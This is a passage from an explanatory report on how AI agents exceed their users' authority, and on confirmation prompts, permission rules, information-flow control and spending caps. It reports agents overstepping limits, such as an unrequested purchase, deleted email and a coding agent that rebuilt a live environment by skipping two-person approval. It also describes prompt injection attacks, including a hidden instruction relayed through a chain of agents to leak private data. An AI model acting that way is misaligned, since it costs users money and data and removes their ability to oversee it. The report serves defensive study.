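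The other study, by Wang and colleagues, used 695 incidents from two public databases, which mostly link to news coverage. The researchers classified 261 as *boundary violations*, in which an agent went further than the user thought they had allowed. In one, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. But this category is broader than what this report means by overreach by agents. In 170 of the 261 incidents, the user was involved at every step. In one of those, an image generator lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot.

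News coverage also favors harmful incidents, and the researchers excluded any incident without an actual failure or harm. An agent that tidied a second folder without asking, and did it well, would probably never appear in their data. More than a third of the overreach in AuthorizationBench was harmless in this way.

### How permission spreads

An agent can exceed its authority during a single task, but one that works for months can also keep and reuse authority that somebody gave it for something else. Wang and colleagues found this in 44 of their incidents. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro took on a bug and inherited the elevated access of the engineer responsible for it. Changes to the live system normally needed approval from two people, but the engineer's access let Kiro skip that step. Kiro decided to delete and rebuild the environment, and an Amazon cloud service in mainland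 China went offline for about 13 hours.

The engineer had that access because of their own role and judgment. Kiro inherited the access without that judgment, and the check that depended on a second person stopped working. Kiro could then change the live system alone, though nobody had decided that it should be able to.

An agent can also keep access after it no longer needs it. *CreepScope* (2026) calls this *privilege creep* and gives the example of an agent that reads a file, changes a setting and then sends a status message. Each step is permitted. But if the agent can still change settings while it is sending the message, a malicious instruction that reaches it then can also make it change settings. Checking each action separately wouldn't reveal the problem, because the agent hasn't yet done anything wrong.

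In other cases, a system keeps using data after the original permission ends. According to Wang and colleagues, Microsoft's Copilot kept returning content from more than 20,000 GitHub repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them. Copilot was still drawing on copies made while the repositories were public.

Permissions can also combine. In the "away" chain, the assistant needs access to both the hub and the mailbox to work out that a parcel will arrive at an empty house. The resident never widened either permission, and someone reviewing each one separately would find nothing unusual.

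Users sometimes give an agent broader permission than they intend. Matt Robb's "Allow Always" setting for Muse covered later messages that he hadn't pictured when he chose it. Software can also broaden permission automatically by turning one approval into a general rule. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a simulation in which a rule that suited one case didn't fit a later one. Users can also trust an agent with more while its settings stay the same, as Yue did by giving the agent a far larger inbox because it had behaved well with a small one.

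Researchers have paid little attention to withdrawing permission from AI agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, found that only 72 of 435 works dealt with authority. Those 72 offered ways to grant and check permission, but almost none to withdraw it during use, let it expire, or check afterwards whether it was still valid when the agent acted. An agent that resets after each task avoids this problem because its permissions end with the task, but it also loses everything useful it learned about its user.

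An agent often loses a user's limits before it loses its permissions. OpenClaw could reach Yue's mailbox because she had connected the account, and that connection survived compaction. Her order to wait was only a sentence in a long conversation, and compaction removed it. Afterwards, the agent apologized and said it would save her instruction as a permanent rule in a file that compaction doesn't erase. That should preserve the rule, but the agent can still delete her email, and the only safeguard is that the model reads the file and follows it.

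## Does asking the user to confirm each action work?

Software can stop an agent before it acts and show a *confirmation prompt*, which asks the user to approve that particular action. This avoids relying on the agent to remember an instruction like Summer Yue's. The prompt protects people only if it reaches someone entitled to decide while there is still time, it makes clear what will happen, and that person thinks about the answer.

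In the "away" chain, the prompt might not reach the resident. If the resident is asleep upstairs and their phone is in a friend's car, the phone's location causes the false "away", and the prompt about cancelling the parcel appears on that same phone, where the one person who could correct the error won't see it.

### The Echo that asked for confirmation

In May 2018, a woman in Portland, Oregon, got a call from one of her husband's employees in Seattle. According to Pullen (2018), in *Amazon Explains Why Woman’s Amazon Alexa Device Randomly Recorded*, he told her to unplug her Alexa devices immediately. The couple's Amazon Echo, a smart speaker with a voice assistant called Alexa, had recorded them at home and sent him the recording. They had been talking about hardwood floors. WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple’s conversation* quotes Amazon's explanation, which describes four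 mistakes in a row:

1. The Echo took a word in the conversation for "Alexa" and began listening for a command.
2. It took a later remark for a request to send a message.
3. Alexa asked aloud, "To whom?" and matched something the couple said to a name in their contact list.
4. Alexa asked aloud whether that was the right contact and took another remark for "right."

The German broadcaster DW reported the same sequence. The couple were in the room when Alexa asked both questions, but they noticed neither. The last question named the contact but omitted the most important fact, that Alexa was about to send a recording of the couple's conversation.

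The confirmation was also an inference, because the Echo checked its earlier guesses by applying the same speech recognition to the same background conversation. The four mistakes weren't independent, although Amazon called the sequence unlikely. After the Echo woke up by mistake, everything it picked up was talk meant for someone else, which made each later mistake much more likely. A North Carolina man had reported a similar case the year before, in which his Echo sent 20 seconds of conversation to his insurance agent.

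A tap on a screen would be better evidence of agreement than speech, because a conversation about floors can't register as a tap. But a tap still wouldn't show that the person had read the question.

### Three ways of giving permission

Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested how well people answer such questions. In the study, 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry each supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day of sorting email, getting to the airport and wrapping up travel plans. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

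Yan compared three designs. Some participants allowed or denied every action themselves. Others had help from a language model that had reviewed each action in advance. It approved eight actions and sent ten to the participant, including all seven that were overreach.

A third group first set standing rules, choosing "allow," "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

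| | Approve each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the user was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent deciding, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Standing rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than approving each action and 14.5 points less than automated review, although the second gap was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but they took time to set, and the total time saved was small enough to be due to chance.

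The rules did little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which sent those decisions back to them during the day. Of the 148 overreach actions that went through in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

The approval rate of 66.8% makes the difference between the groups look slightly larger than it was, because participants who had chosen "never" for a category no longer saw prompts about it. But of all overreach actions, including those that led to no prompt, about 60% went through under standing rules and 40% when participants were asked about each action.

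Both actions in the private information category were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without interfering with the day's tasks. Ten of the 35 participants chose "never". Another 23 chose "ask" and then approved 32 of the 46 requests. But they had no way of knowing that the assistant would never need private information. Across all categories, "never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions, but also 11 actions that the user's tasks required.

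### Is an approved action still overreach?

Yan counted an unrequested action as overreach even after the participant approved it. Under the definition of authority used here, informed approval extends the agent's authority, so an action outside the original request can be allowed by the time it happens. Someone offered $12 travel insurance may want it. Most participants in every group approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many people would consider helpful. Excluding that call lowers the approval rates to 32%, 40% and 61% but doesn't change the order of the three designs.

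Some approvals are harder to explain as considered choices. Before the simulated day began, participants answered questions about similar actions. The standing-rules group later saw prompts for 56 overreach actions of a kind they had said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24. They may have changed their minds when they saw the details, or clicked without much thought.

A scripted day lets everyone see the same actions, which would be impossible with real inboxes. But nobody could lose money or have a private message read, and people may be more careful with their own accounts. Overreach made up 39% of the actions, far more than in ordinary use. The session took about 11 minutes, so it can't show what happens after months of prompts.

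Not all participants were randomly assigned to a group, because Yan later recruited extra people for the standing-rules design alone. The original random sample had only 16 people in that group, and the gap between them and the people who approved each action was 25.0 points.

The experiment can't show why people with standing rules approved more. They don't seem to have rushed, since they spent about nine seconds on each prompt, compared with eight in the group that approved everything. Setting rules may have made them feel that the dangerous actions were already handled, but the designs differed in too many ways to test this. All three groups reported feeling similarly in control, so a user's sense of control is a poor measure of how much a design protects them.

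### Do people stop reading prompts?

*Habituation* is the tendency to respond less to a signal after many repetitions. Concern about repeated requests is much older than AI agents. Yan cites 2008 research on the burden of reading privacy policies, and a 2012 study of Android phones as evidence that people may overlook or misunderstand the permissions an app requests. South warned in 2025 that, as agents spread, users would face thousands of authorization requests and might start approving them by reflex.

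The best current figures come from coding agents, which ask before running commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. The company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

Careful users may also approve requests at such a high rate, so the rate alone can't distinguish them from users who click "yes" every time. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from inside OpenAI. Out of 10,000 actions by the company's coding agent Codex, 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. An automated reviewer handled those 720 instead and rejected seven. If the reviewer was roughly right, a perfectly attentive person would have approved about 99% of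 the requests.

A better test is to include a request that everyone should refuse. Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers through a research company. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

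The testers also did worse as they saw more prompts, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits habituation, but people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the later group may contain more of them. Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous command at random. The testers also had no projects of their own to lose, and the company published the results to explain why it was replacing manual approval. Even so, testers missed most of the dangerous commands early in a session, so tiredness can hardly be the only reason people miss them.

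Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Another model found seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with automated review. Users choose their own mode and may prefer manual approval for riskier work, so this difference is weaker evidence than the experiment.

### What people do to avoid prompts

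Many people respond to frequent prompts by turning them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues report that some Codex users at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python." This exception is broader than it looks because Python is a general programming language, which the agent could use to delete or upload files.

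Users seem to rely less on approving each action as they gain experience. According to Anthropic data reported by The Decoder, new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% after some 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop checking each step and intervene when something goes wrong.

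Interrupting an agent can work if the user is watching and the action is slow or easy to undo. Yue was watching OpenClaw but still couldn't stop it in time. The user can't stop a message containing a home address once the agent has sent it.

Companies are moving away from asking users to confirm every action. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on several of its plans. Michael and Roesner's *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, found that commercial agents tend to either ask for permission constantly or use AI safeguards that users can't always control.

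### Approving a plan instead of each step

An agent could show its whole plan at the start and ask for one decision. People engage more with plans than with individual permission requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. But users often reject a plan because they want a different approach, so the higher rate doesn't show that people are better at finding dangerous steps in a plan.

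*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested user involvement in planning and in execution with 248 people. An assistant planned and carried out six simulated tasks, including paying a credit card bill and planning a trip to Japan. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each step, some could do both, and some could do neither.

Three of the six plans had flaws. Of the participants who couldn't edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed one to give the right result. Letting people edit the plans didn't significantly improve this judgment on any task, and it slightly lowered the plans' average quality, mostly because people changed correct plans.

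Mistakes occurred both in the assistant's plans and in how it carried them out. In a currency task, the plan combined two transactions into one step, so the assistant carried out only one of them. Nobody who only approved the steps completed the task correctly, compared with 10% to 13% of those who could edit the plan. In the travel task, the plan was fine, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Approving each step raised the share of correct results in this task from 6% to 23%.

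Across all six tasks, neither kind of user involvement reliably improved the results, and both made the work more demanding. The study by He and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, a very old model by current standards. Newer assistants write better plans, but a mistake in an otherwise excellent plan may be even harder to notice.

### A few checkpoints along the way

Prompts can also come at selected points during a task. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people supervise agents. The participants commonly looked at the result, went back to find the first wrong step, corrected it, and had the agent redo everything after it. An early mistake that nobody notices at the time can therefore mean redoing much of the task. But one participant said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself."

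The researchers used this pattern to build a model that chooses checkpoints to minimize the expected total time. The model uses the chance that each step is right and the time needed to confirm steps, find errors and redo steps. In one simulated shopping task, the agent had eight steps and got each one right 87.5% of the time. It would finish without an error only 34% of the time (0.875⁸), so stopping partway for confirmation was likely to save work.

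In the main experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents, either with these checkpoints or with a single check at the end. Checkpoints cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.5%), and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. Almost all of the saving came from early mistakes, where checkpoints cut the time by about 29%. For late mistakes, they added 4.5%. Each check also took 38% less time than one at the end, because there was less to review. Participants did not try approving every step, so the experiment did not measure how much better a few checkpoints would be than constant prompts.

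The time saved by checkpoints depends on the agent making many mistakes. If the shopping agent got each step right 99% of the time, it would finish without an error in 92% of runs, and most checkpoints would interrupt work that was going well. But a more reliable agent can still do something its user never wanted. Zhou and colleagues accounted only for time, and they suggest that future systems require a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

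### What a prompt should say

A prompt like "Allow Always" doesn't tell the user what the consequences of approving it will be, as Matt Robb discovered with Muse. Plain language probably helps, but it isn't enough to prevent bad approvals. Every prompt in Yan's experiment named the action and any recipient, amount or data involved, yet participants who saw every prompt still approved 40% of the overreach. Because all groups saw the same descriptions, the experiment can't show whether technical descriptions would have led to worse decisions.

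The prompts also didn't show whether the user had asked for the action, so participants had to compare each action with their original instructions from memory. "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass" describes the purchase clearly, but "You didn't ask for this" might be more useful. That wording would need testing, and the software would have to identify what the user had asked for, which agents often get wrong.

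More explanation from an agent can make people overconfident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using an agent that browses the web. In the first study, participants found the agent's record of its steps long and tiring to read, and they missed small errors that mattered. One participant who ordered a pizza and some side dishes believed the agent's record, which listed three items in the cart, when the cart contained only two.

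The researchers then built a display that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Twelve people are too few for precise estimates, and these tasks tested whether an answer was correct, not whether an action was allowed. But a permission prompt written by the agent has the same weakness as the pizza record, since it describes the situation as the agent understands it.

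Some users depend more than others on the agent's descriptions of its actions. *Are We There Yet?* (2026) studied blind people using agents on desktop computers. Participants wanted the agent to explain its plans and check its assumptions before doing anything ambiguous, consequential or hard to verify. One asked for a prompt "before clicking something important." If the agent describes an action wrongly, a user who can't see the screen may have no other description to check it against.

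### Fewer prompts or a prompt every time?

If an agent asks every time, nobody has to decide in advance which actions matter. An agent that asks only about important actions can misjudge which ones are important. In the "away" chain, the assistant might treat cancelling the parcel as a minor convenience because it believes the house is empty. Constant prompts also show users what an agent is doing, and in Yan's experiment they blocked the most overreach. Agents that consulted the user also overreached less in AuthorizationBench, but the user there was simulated and did not tire of prompts.

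The main argument against asking about every action is that people pay less attention as they answer more prompts. Taken at face value, Anthropic's rates imply that a user who has seen only a few prompts catches 17% of unwanted actions, while one who has already answered dozens catches 5%. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a day. Asking about ten of them would catch more unwanted actions than asking about all 100 if those ten include at least 30% of the unwanted ones (5 ÷ 17). A fairly crude rule, such as always asking before deleting, paying or contacting a stranger, could probably include that many.

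But showing fewer prompts doesn't automatically make people more careful. In Yan's experiment, the two groups that saw fewer prompts approved overreach at higher rates than the group that saw all 18. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so fewer prompts might still help over a long day. But if people catch only 17% of unwanted actions when they are fresh, they would miss the other 83% even with perfectly chosen prompts.

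Several products already divide actions by risk. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* states that everyday low-risk actions should run freely and riskier ones should stop for review. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks before taking actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. This seems better than a single rule for all actions, because the agent can reserve prompts for cases where the user knows something it doesn't.

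The parcel is such a case, since the resident knows whether they are at home. Changing the heating by a few degrees hardly needs a prompt, but before cancelling a delivery the assistant could write, "Your phone left the house at 8:40, so the hub inferred that you're out. You only asked me to track today's parcel. Do you want me to cancel it?" A resident who read this would see the mistake at once. The assistant would need to send the message somewhere other than the missing phone, such as a screen in the house.

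The agent must then decide what to do if nobody answers. For actions that are easy to reverse, Yan suggests a short countdown, after which the agent goes ahead unless the user stops it. That would suit the thermostat. If nobody answers about the parcel, the agent should leave the delivery as planned, because someone asleep upstairs can't object to a change.

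## Can limits be enforced without asking the user each time?

An agent affects the outside world by calling tools, so a separate program can check each call before it reaches the tool and block those that aren't allowed. If the assistant in the "away" chain tries to cancel the delivery while the resident is asleep, that program can block the call without waiting for anyone to answer a prompt. Many agents lack such a check. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of several common agent frameworks, found that they let developers choose which tools an agent gets but don't, by default, check whether each call is authorized.

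### Rules over tools and their arguments

The simplest check compares each call with a list of rules. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system whose rules name a tool and set conditions on its *arguments*, the details that the agent fills in, such as a recipient or an amount. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. If the resident asks the assistant to track today's parcel and report when it is due, the rules might look like this:

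| Tool | Progent allows the call if |
|---|---|
| Read email | The sender is the courier |
| Look up a delivery | The tracking number belongs to today's parcel |
| Message someone | The recipient is the resident |

When the assistant reads "away" and tries to cancel the delivery, Progent blocks the call because no rule covers that tool. It returns an error explaining why, so the assistant can go back to tracking. The check doesn't depend on whether anyone is home, so it works just as well when "away" is wrong.

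A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver (a program that checks logical formulas) compares the old rules with the new ones to keep the model from adding permissions unnoticed. A change that only removes permissions takes effect at once, but one that adds any needs approval.

Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the agent may only search for that email. The list requires posting a summary to Slack, a workplace messaging service, so the model proposes adding tools to read other emails and post messages, which someone must approve. Once the agent learns the user's Slack name, the rules automatically narrow to allow messages only to that name.

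Progent reduced the success rate of prompt injection attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another, ASB. Agents still completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. The researchers had the system accept every proposed expansion, to represent a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. These agents ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

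The tests measured resistance to attackers, which isn't the same as preventing overreach. An agent under ordinary pressure may overstep using a tool the rules allow. In AuthorizationBench, ordinary pressure led to at least as much overreach as malicious instructions did.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses the permission scopes that services such as Gmail already define for OAuth, instead of having a language model write the rules. Each scope covers a group of tools, and a scope that covers more tools counts as broader. The agent submits a plan, MiniScope calculates the smallest set of scopes the plan needs, and the user approves any that are new. MiniScope then checks each call and keeps the user's credentials away from the agent.

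In tests with invented requests for ten real apps, these steps added 1% to 7% to the running time. When language models chose the permissions themselves, commercial models reached 70% to 83% optimality and open models reached 20% to 34%.

In the "away" chain, MiniScope would block the cancellation only if the courier has separate scopes for viewing and managing deliveries. *AC4A* (2026) offers finer control by setting permissions on resources, such as part of a calendar, instead of on tool calls. Its case studies include Outlook Calendar and Expedia, but someone first has to describe which resources each call affects.

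There may also be more than one smallest set of permissions. To track a parcel, the assistant could read the courier's emails or log in to the resident's courier account. Neither permission includes the other, and people may disagree about which is more intrusive. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope resolves such choices with a cost formula but doesn't discuss whether the answer is unique. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) adds that the calculation may come too late, because every permission in a plan can be necessary for that plan even though a less intrusive plan would have done the job.

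The best argument for these checks is that they still work after the model has gone wrong. In a local experiment reported in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), systems with broad credentials carried out 1,649 requests outside the task, while systems with credentials limited to the task carried out none. The paper also reports low task completion in a separate test on AgentDojo, so limits that stop unwanted actions don't guarantee a useful agent.

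### Do fixed rules fit open-ended requests?

People often delegate without knowing what the work will involve. An assistant told on Monday to "deal with my parcels this week" may learn only on Wednesday that one parcel needs a customs form. Rules written on Monday could stop the assistant from completing the form, while rules loose enough to allow for every possibility would hardly limit it.

Shi and colleagues tested this objection by running Progent with different settings. When the initial rules stayed fixed for the whole task, attacks still succeeded much less often than with no defense, because many requests stated their goal clearly enough. When the rules could change and the system accepted every expansion, agents completed more tasks than with fixed rules, and fewer attacks succeeded. Refusing all expansions but allowing the rules to narrow gave the lowest attack rate of the automatic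 settings.

The objection is right about rules that never change, but few changes needed a decision from anyone, since only 6% of the updates to Progent's rules on AgentDojo added permissions. That is a share of updates, not tasks, so a user can't work out from it how many prompts to expect in a day. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use with MiniScope and got confirmation rates between 18% and 60%, depending on the type of user. Neither result comes from people using an agent for their own work.

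The objection is harder to answer for the first rules. If the resident says "deal with my parcels," the model that writes the rules must infer whether this includes cancelling them. If the rules it writes allow cancellation, the solver can't detect an expansion, because the permission was there from the start. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous request can produce rules that are too broad. Moving the decision out of the agent therefore doesn't remove the need to interpret the user's request.

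Zhou and Zhang suggest granting authority in stages. The agent gets limited access to explore, works out a plan, and requests approval for anything more. The assistant could read the delivery notice and look up the courier's options but would need separate permission to change anything. This seems a sensible default for parcels, but it works less well for a private mailbox, where the user may object to the reading itself.

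### Predicting what the user would allow

Software can learn from a person's earlier decisions instead of applying fixed rules. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide which data it could share with which tools. Their predictor gives a language model the person's past answers, background such as age and attitude to privacy, and recommendations based on people who answered similarly.

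The predictor matched 85.1% of the decisions that the researchers had held back for testing, but participants allowed 69% of the requests, so a program that allowed every request would have been right that often. With no past answers from the person, the predictor's accuracy was 66.9%, slightly worse than allowing every request. Past answers about one to four tasks raised it to 77.7%. The researchers counted only "always share" and "never share" answers, which probably made people look more predictable than they are.

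The predictor allowed 15.2% of the requests that people had refused and refused 14.8% of those they had allowed. A wrong refusal may lead to an extra question or an unfinished task, but after a wrong approval, a company may already have the user's passport number.

Software could act only on confident predictions and leave the rest to the user. The published rates imply the following for 1,000 requests:

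| | Decided automatically | Decided wrongly | Left for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use every prediction | 1,000 | about 149 | 0 |
| Use only confident predictions | 259 | about 15 | 741 |

The second option avoids most of the mistakes but loses most of the benefit, since the user still has to answer nearly three-quarters of the questions.

Accuracy was lowest for smart-home requests, at 80.1%, mostly because the system wrongly predicted that people would refuse to share data. In the "away" chain, suppose the resident has already let the thermostat and a lighting app use the hub's status. The system might predict, perhaps correctly, that the resident would let the parcel assistant use it too. But Wu and colleagues predicted decisions about sharing data, not about taking actions, so a correct prediction would settle the use of "away" without authorizing the cancellation.

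Another approach is to turn a user's single answer into a broader rule. In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a system for comparing permission designs and tested six of them in three scenarios, with three kinds of simulated user. One design works this way, according to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* A resident who approves one cancellation during a holiday might end up with the rule "cancel deliveries whenever the hub reports 'away.'" The assistant would then also cancel deliveries on the morning when the hub reports "away" but the resident is asleep upstairs.

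Brigham and colleagues found that no design was best in every case. User input could considerably improve privacy and security, and AI assistance could reduce the effort required of users, but user fatigue changed the results. If software turns a user's decision into a broader rule, the user should at least see that rule and be able to delete it. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner found two proposals that update their policies from individual answers but give users no way to prevent or reverse the update.

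### Keeping untrusted data out of the plan

*Information-flow control* labels data by source and keeps track of the labels as software combines the data. A summary of a stranger's email, for example, carries the same warning label as the email. The software can then stop data with that label from influencing sensitive actions.

CaMeL, a design for defending agents against prompt injection, enforces limits using two language models. One receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program containing every step. The other reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material but can't call tools. A separate program carries out the steps, tracks where each value came from and checks any security rules before each tool call. A malicious email can distort the second model's summary, but it can't add a step to the first model's program.

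FIDES, a related design, labels data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is, and tracks those labels as the agent reads and acts. Someone has to choose the labels for each source in advance. For example, they might label a bank's own records as trustworthy and incoming messages as untrustworthy.

If the resident asks only for tracking, CaMeL's first model writes a program that looks up the parcel and sends the resident a message. The hub's status arrives later as data, so it can't add a cancellation. But if the resident says, "Cancel today's delivery if I'm out," the program includes a cancellation that depends on the status. CaMeL allows this because data can determine which of the plan's existing branches runs. If the resident is home but their phone is in a friend's car, the hub wrongly reports "away" and the program cancels the delivery.

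A FIDES-style rule could stop untrustworthy data from triggering a cancellation. But it would probably label data from the resident's own hub as trustworthy, and neither that label nor a valid signature guarantees that the hub's inference is true.

Published descriptions of CaMeL differ on how much it reduces task completion. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stopped nearly all prompt injection attacks in AgentDojo while completing tasks at a comparable rate. Shi and colleagues object that it affects task completion and that developers have to change the agent's internal design to use it. By contrast, developers could add Progent as a separate layer.

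CaMeL was also built for a single agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) shows how its protection can fail in a chain of agents even when every agent has it. In the paper's demonstration, one agent retrieved records that contained a hidden instruction. The main agent treated the records as untrusted data but included a summary of them in its message to a third agent. The third agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so it followed the hidden instruction and sent private information to an outsider.

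The "away" chain has the same weak point even without an attacker. The assistant receives the hub's status as data, but once it writes "The customer is away, please cancel," the courier's agent receives the inference and the instruction as one request.

Peters-Gill and colleagues' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, and the receiving agent's planning model receives only the instructions. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Separate protection stopped nearly all of these attacks, so the demonstrated gap matters mainly because a determined attacker could target it. Multi-CaMeL reduced task completion, but only modestly with the most capable models. It also requires both sides to use the same protocol, which is easier within one company than between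 an assistant and a courier.

### Letting an inference suggest but not decide

A *provenance condition* limits what a piece of information may cause according to where it came from. For actions already within the assistant's authority, a household might use conditions like these:

| What "away" is based on | Suggest an action | Take a reversible action | Take an irreversible action |
|---|---|---|---|
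| The resident said so today | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The hub inferred it from sensors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nobody recorded the source | Yes | No | No |

In the "away" chain, the thermostat could lower the heating, but the assistant could only suggest cancelling the parcel. This limit would protect the sleeping resident even if they had authorized cancellations, whereas a rule about which tools the assistant may use would allow the cancellation.

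In the house that is empty 10% of the time, about 32 of every 100 "away" reports were false. The condition would prevent a wrong cancellation in those 32 cases but delay the assistant in the other 68, when the resident really was out. For parcels, this seems worthwhile, because an unnecessary delivery attempt usually does less harm than a missed medicine.

Zhou and Zhang defend a similar distinction between informing a decision and authorizing one. An agent can use a trusted directory to find the address of Alice, whom the user has approved as a recipient, but a request in a document to copy in Bob doesn't make him an approved recipient, however relevant the document is. They also warn against judging influence by the length of a message, since a single "yes" can release confidential data. "Away" is just as short and can cancel a delivery. They support their argument with examples rather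 than experiments.

Nobody appears to have tested a rule of this kind on inferences about users. In the closest study, by Zhan and colleagues, models made far fewer wrong decisions when a structured label showed the authority behind each stored claim. Those claims came from things people had said, not from sensors, and the models decided how to act on the labels. An external check would take that decision away from the models but would depend on accurate labels. Wang and colleagues found little reporting of protection against tampering in their survey of agent records.

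It can also be hard to decide what counts as reversible. The resident may be able to undo a cancellation only until the courier loads the van. Telling the courier that nobody is home is irreversible. Even lowering the heating could harm a frail person on a cold night, so the classification has to depend on who lives in the house as well as which tool the agent calls.

### Delay, undo and spending caps

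Some limits reduce the damage from a wrong decision instead of preventing the decision. A delay, for example, allows time for new evidence to arrive. Suppose the assistant decides at 9:00 to cancel the parcel, and the courier accepts changes until noon. The control software could hold the request until 11:45 and check the hub again before sending it. If the resident gets up at 10:00 and sets off the hall sensor, the software drops the request. The delay doesn't help if they sleep until 1:00, because the software will already have sent the request.

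Without the second check, the delay only postpones the mistake. The check can also catch a change in permission. Zhou and Zhang point out that approval may lapse while an action is queued, so the software should confirm that the approval still applies when the action takes effect.

An action can be undone only if the service at the end of the chain supports it. The courier might let the assistant restore the delivery or book another for the next day, though the resident would still lose a day. Zhou and Zhang note that withdrawing an agent's access doesn't cancel a request it has already submitted and can't recall information that a recipient has.

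A spending cap wouldn't stop the "away" chain from cancelling the parcel, because cancelling is free. A cap on the number of changes could keep one false status from cancelling a week of deliveries, but it would still allow the first mistake.

Agents that share a spending limit can together exceed it, as the two calendar agents could, unless the system keeps a common total. Zhou and Zhang add that the system must check that total and reserve the purchase amount in a single step. Otherwise, two agents could both claim the same remaining money.

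Retries cause a similar problem. If a shop doesn't respond in time, the agent can't tell whether the purchase went through. Ordinary software can resend the request with the same identifier, so the shop can recognize the duplicate. An agent built on a language model may instead revise its plan and change the order slightly or try another shop, so the identifier no longer matches. Until the first shop confirms what happened, the system should count the item as possibly bought.

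A cap must also check the correct amount. *Janus* (2026), a different system from Brigham and colleagues' project of the same name, places a check between an agent and its payments. When the model's instructions left out the lending limit, the model approved as many as six loans above it, and the check refused all six. In further tests, where an automatic approver accepted every loan, the check refused all 41 loans that the agent declared as over the limit but allowed seven for which the agent declared less than the amount requested. The paper states that the system doesn't compare the declaration with its source. A household spending cap would have the same gap if it relied on the price the assistant reported.

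### Which of these designs are in products?

Products use few of these enforcement methods so far. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions, published between 2024 and 2026, and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Twelve of the proposals enforce their limits without relying on an AI model's judgment, although three of those twelve do so by asking the user. Of the 21, twelve reduce the work of setting permissions and eleven define permissions in a mathematically precise way. None fully does all three, and none proves that its enforcement software is correct.

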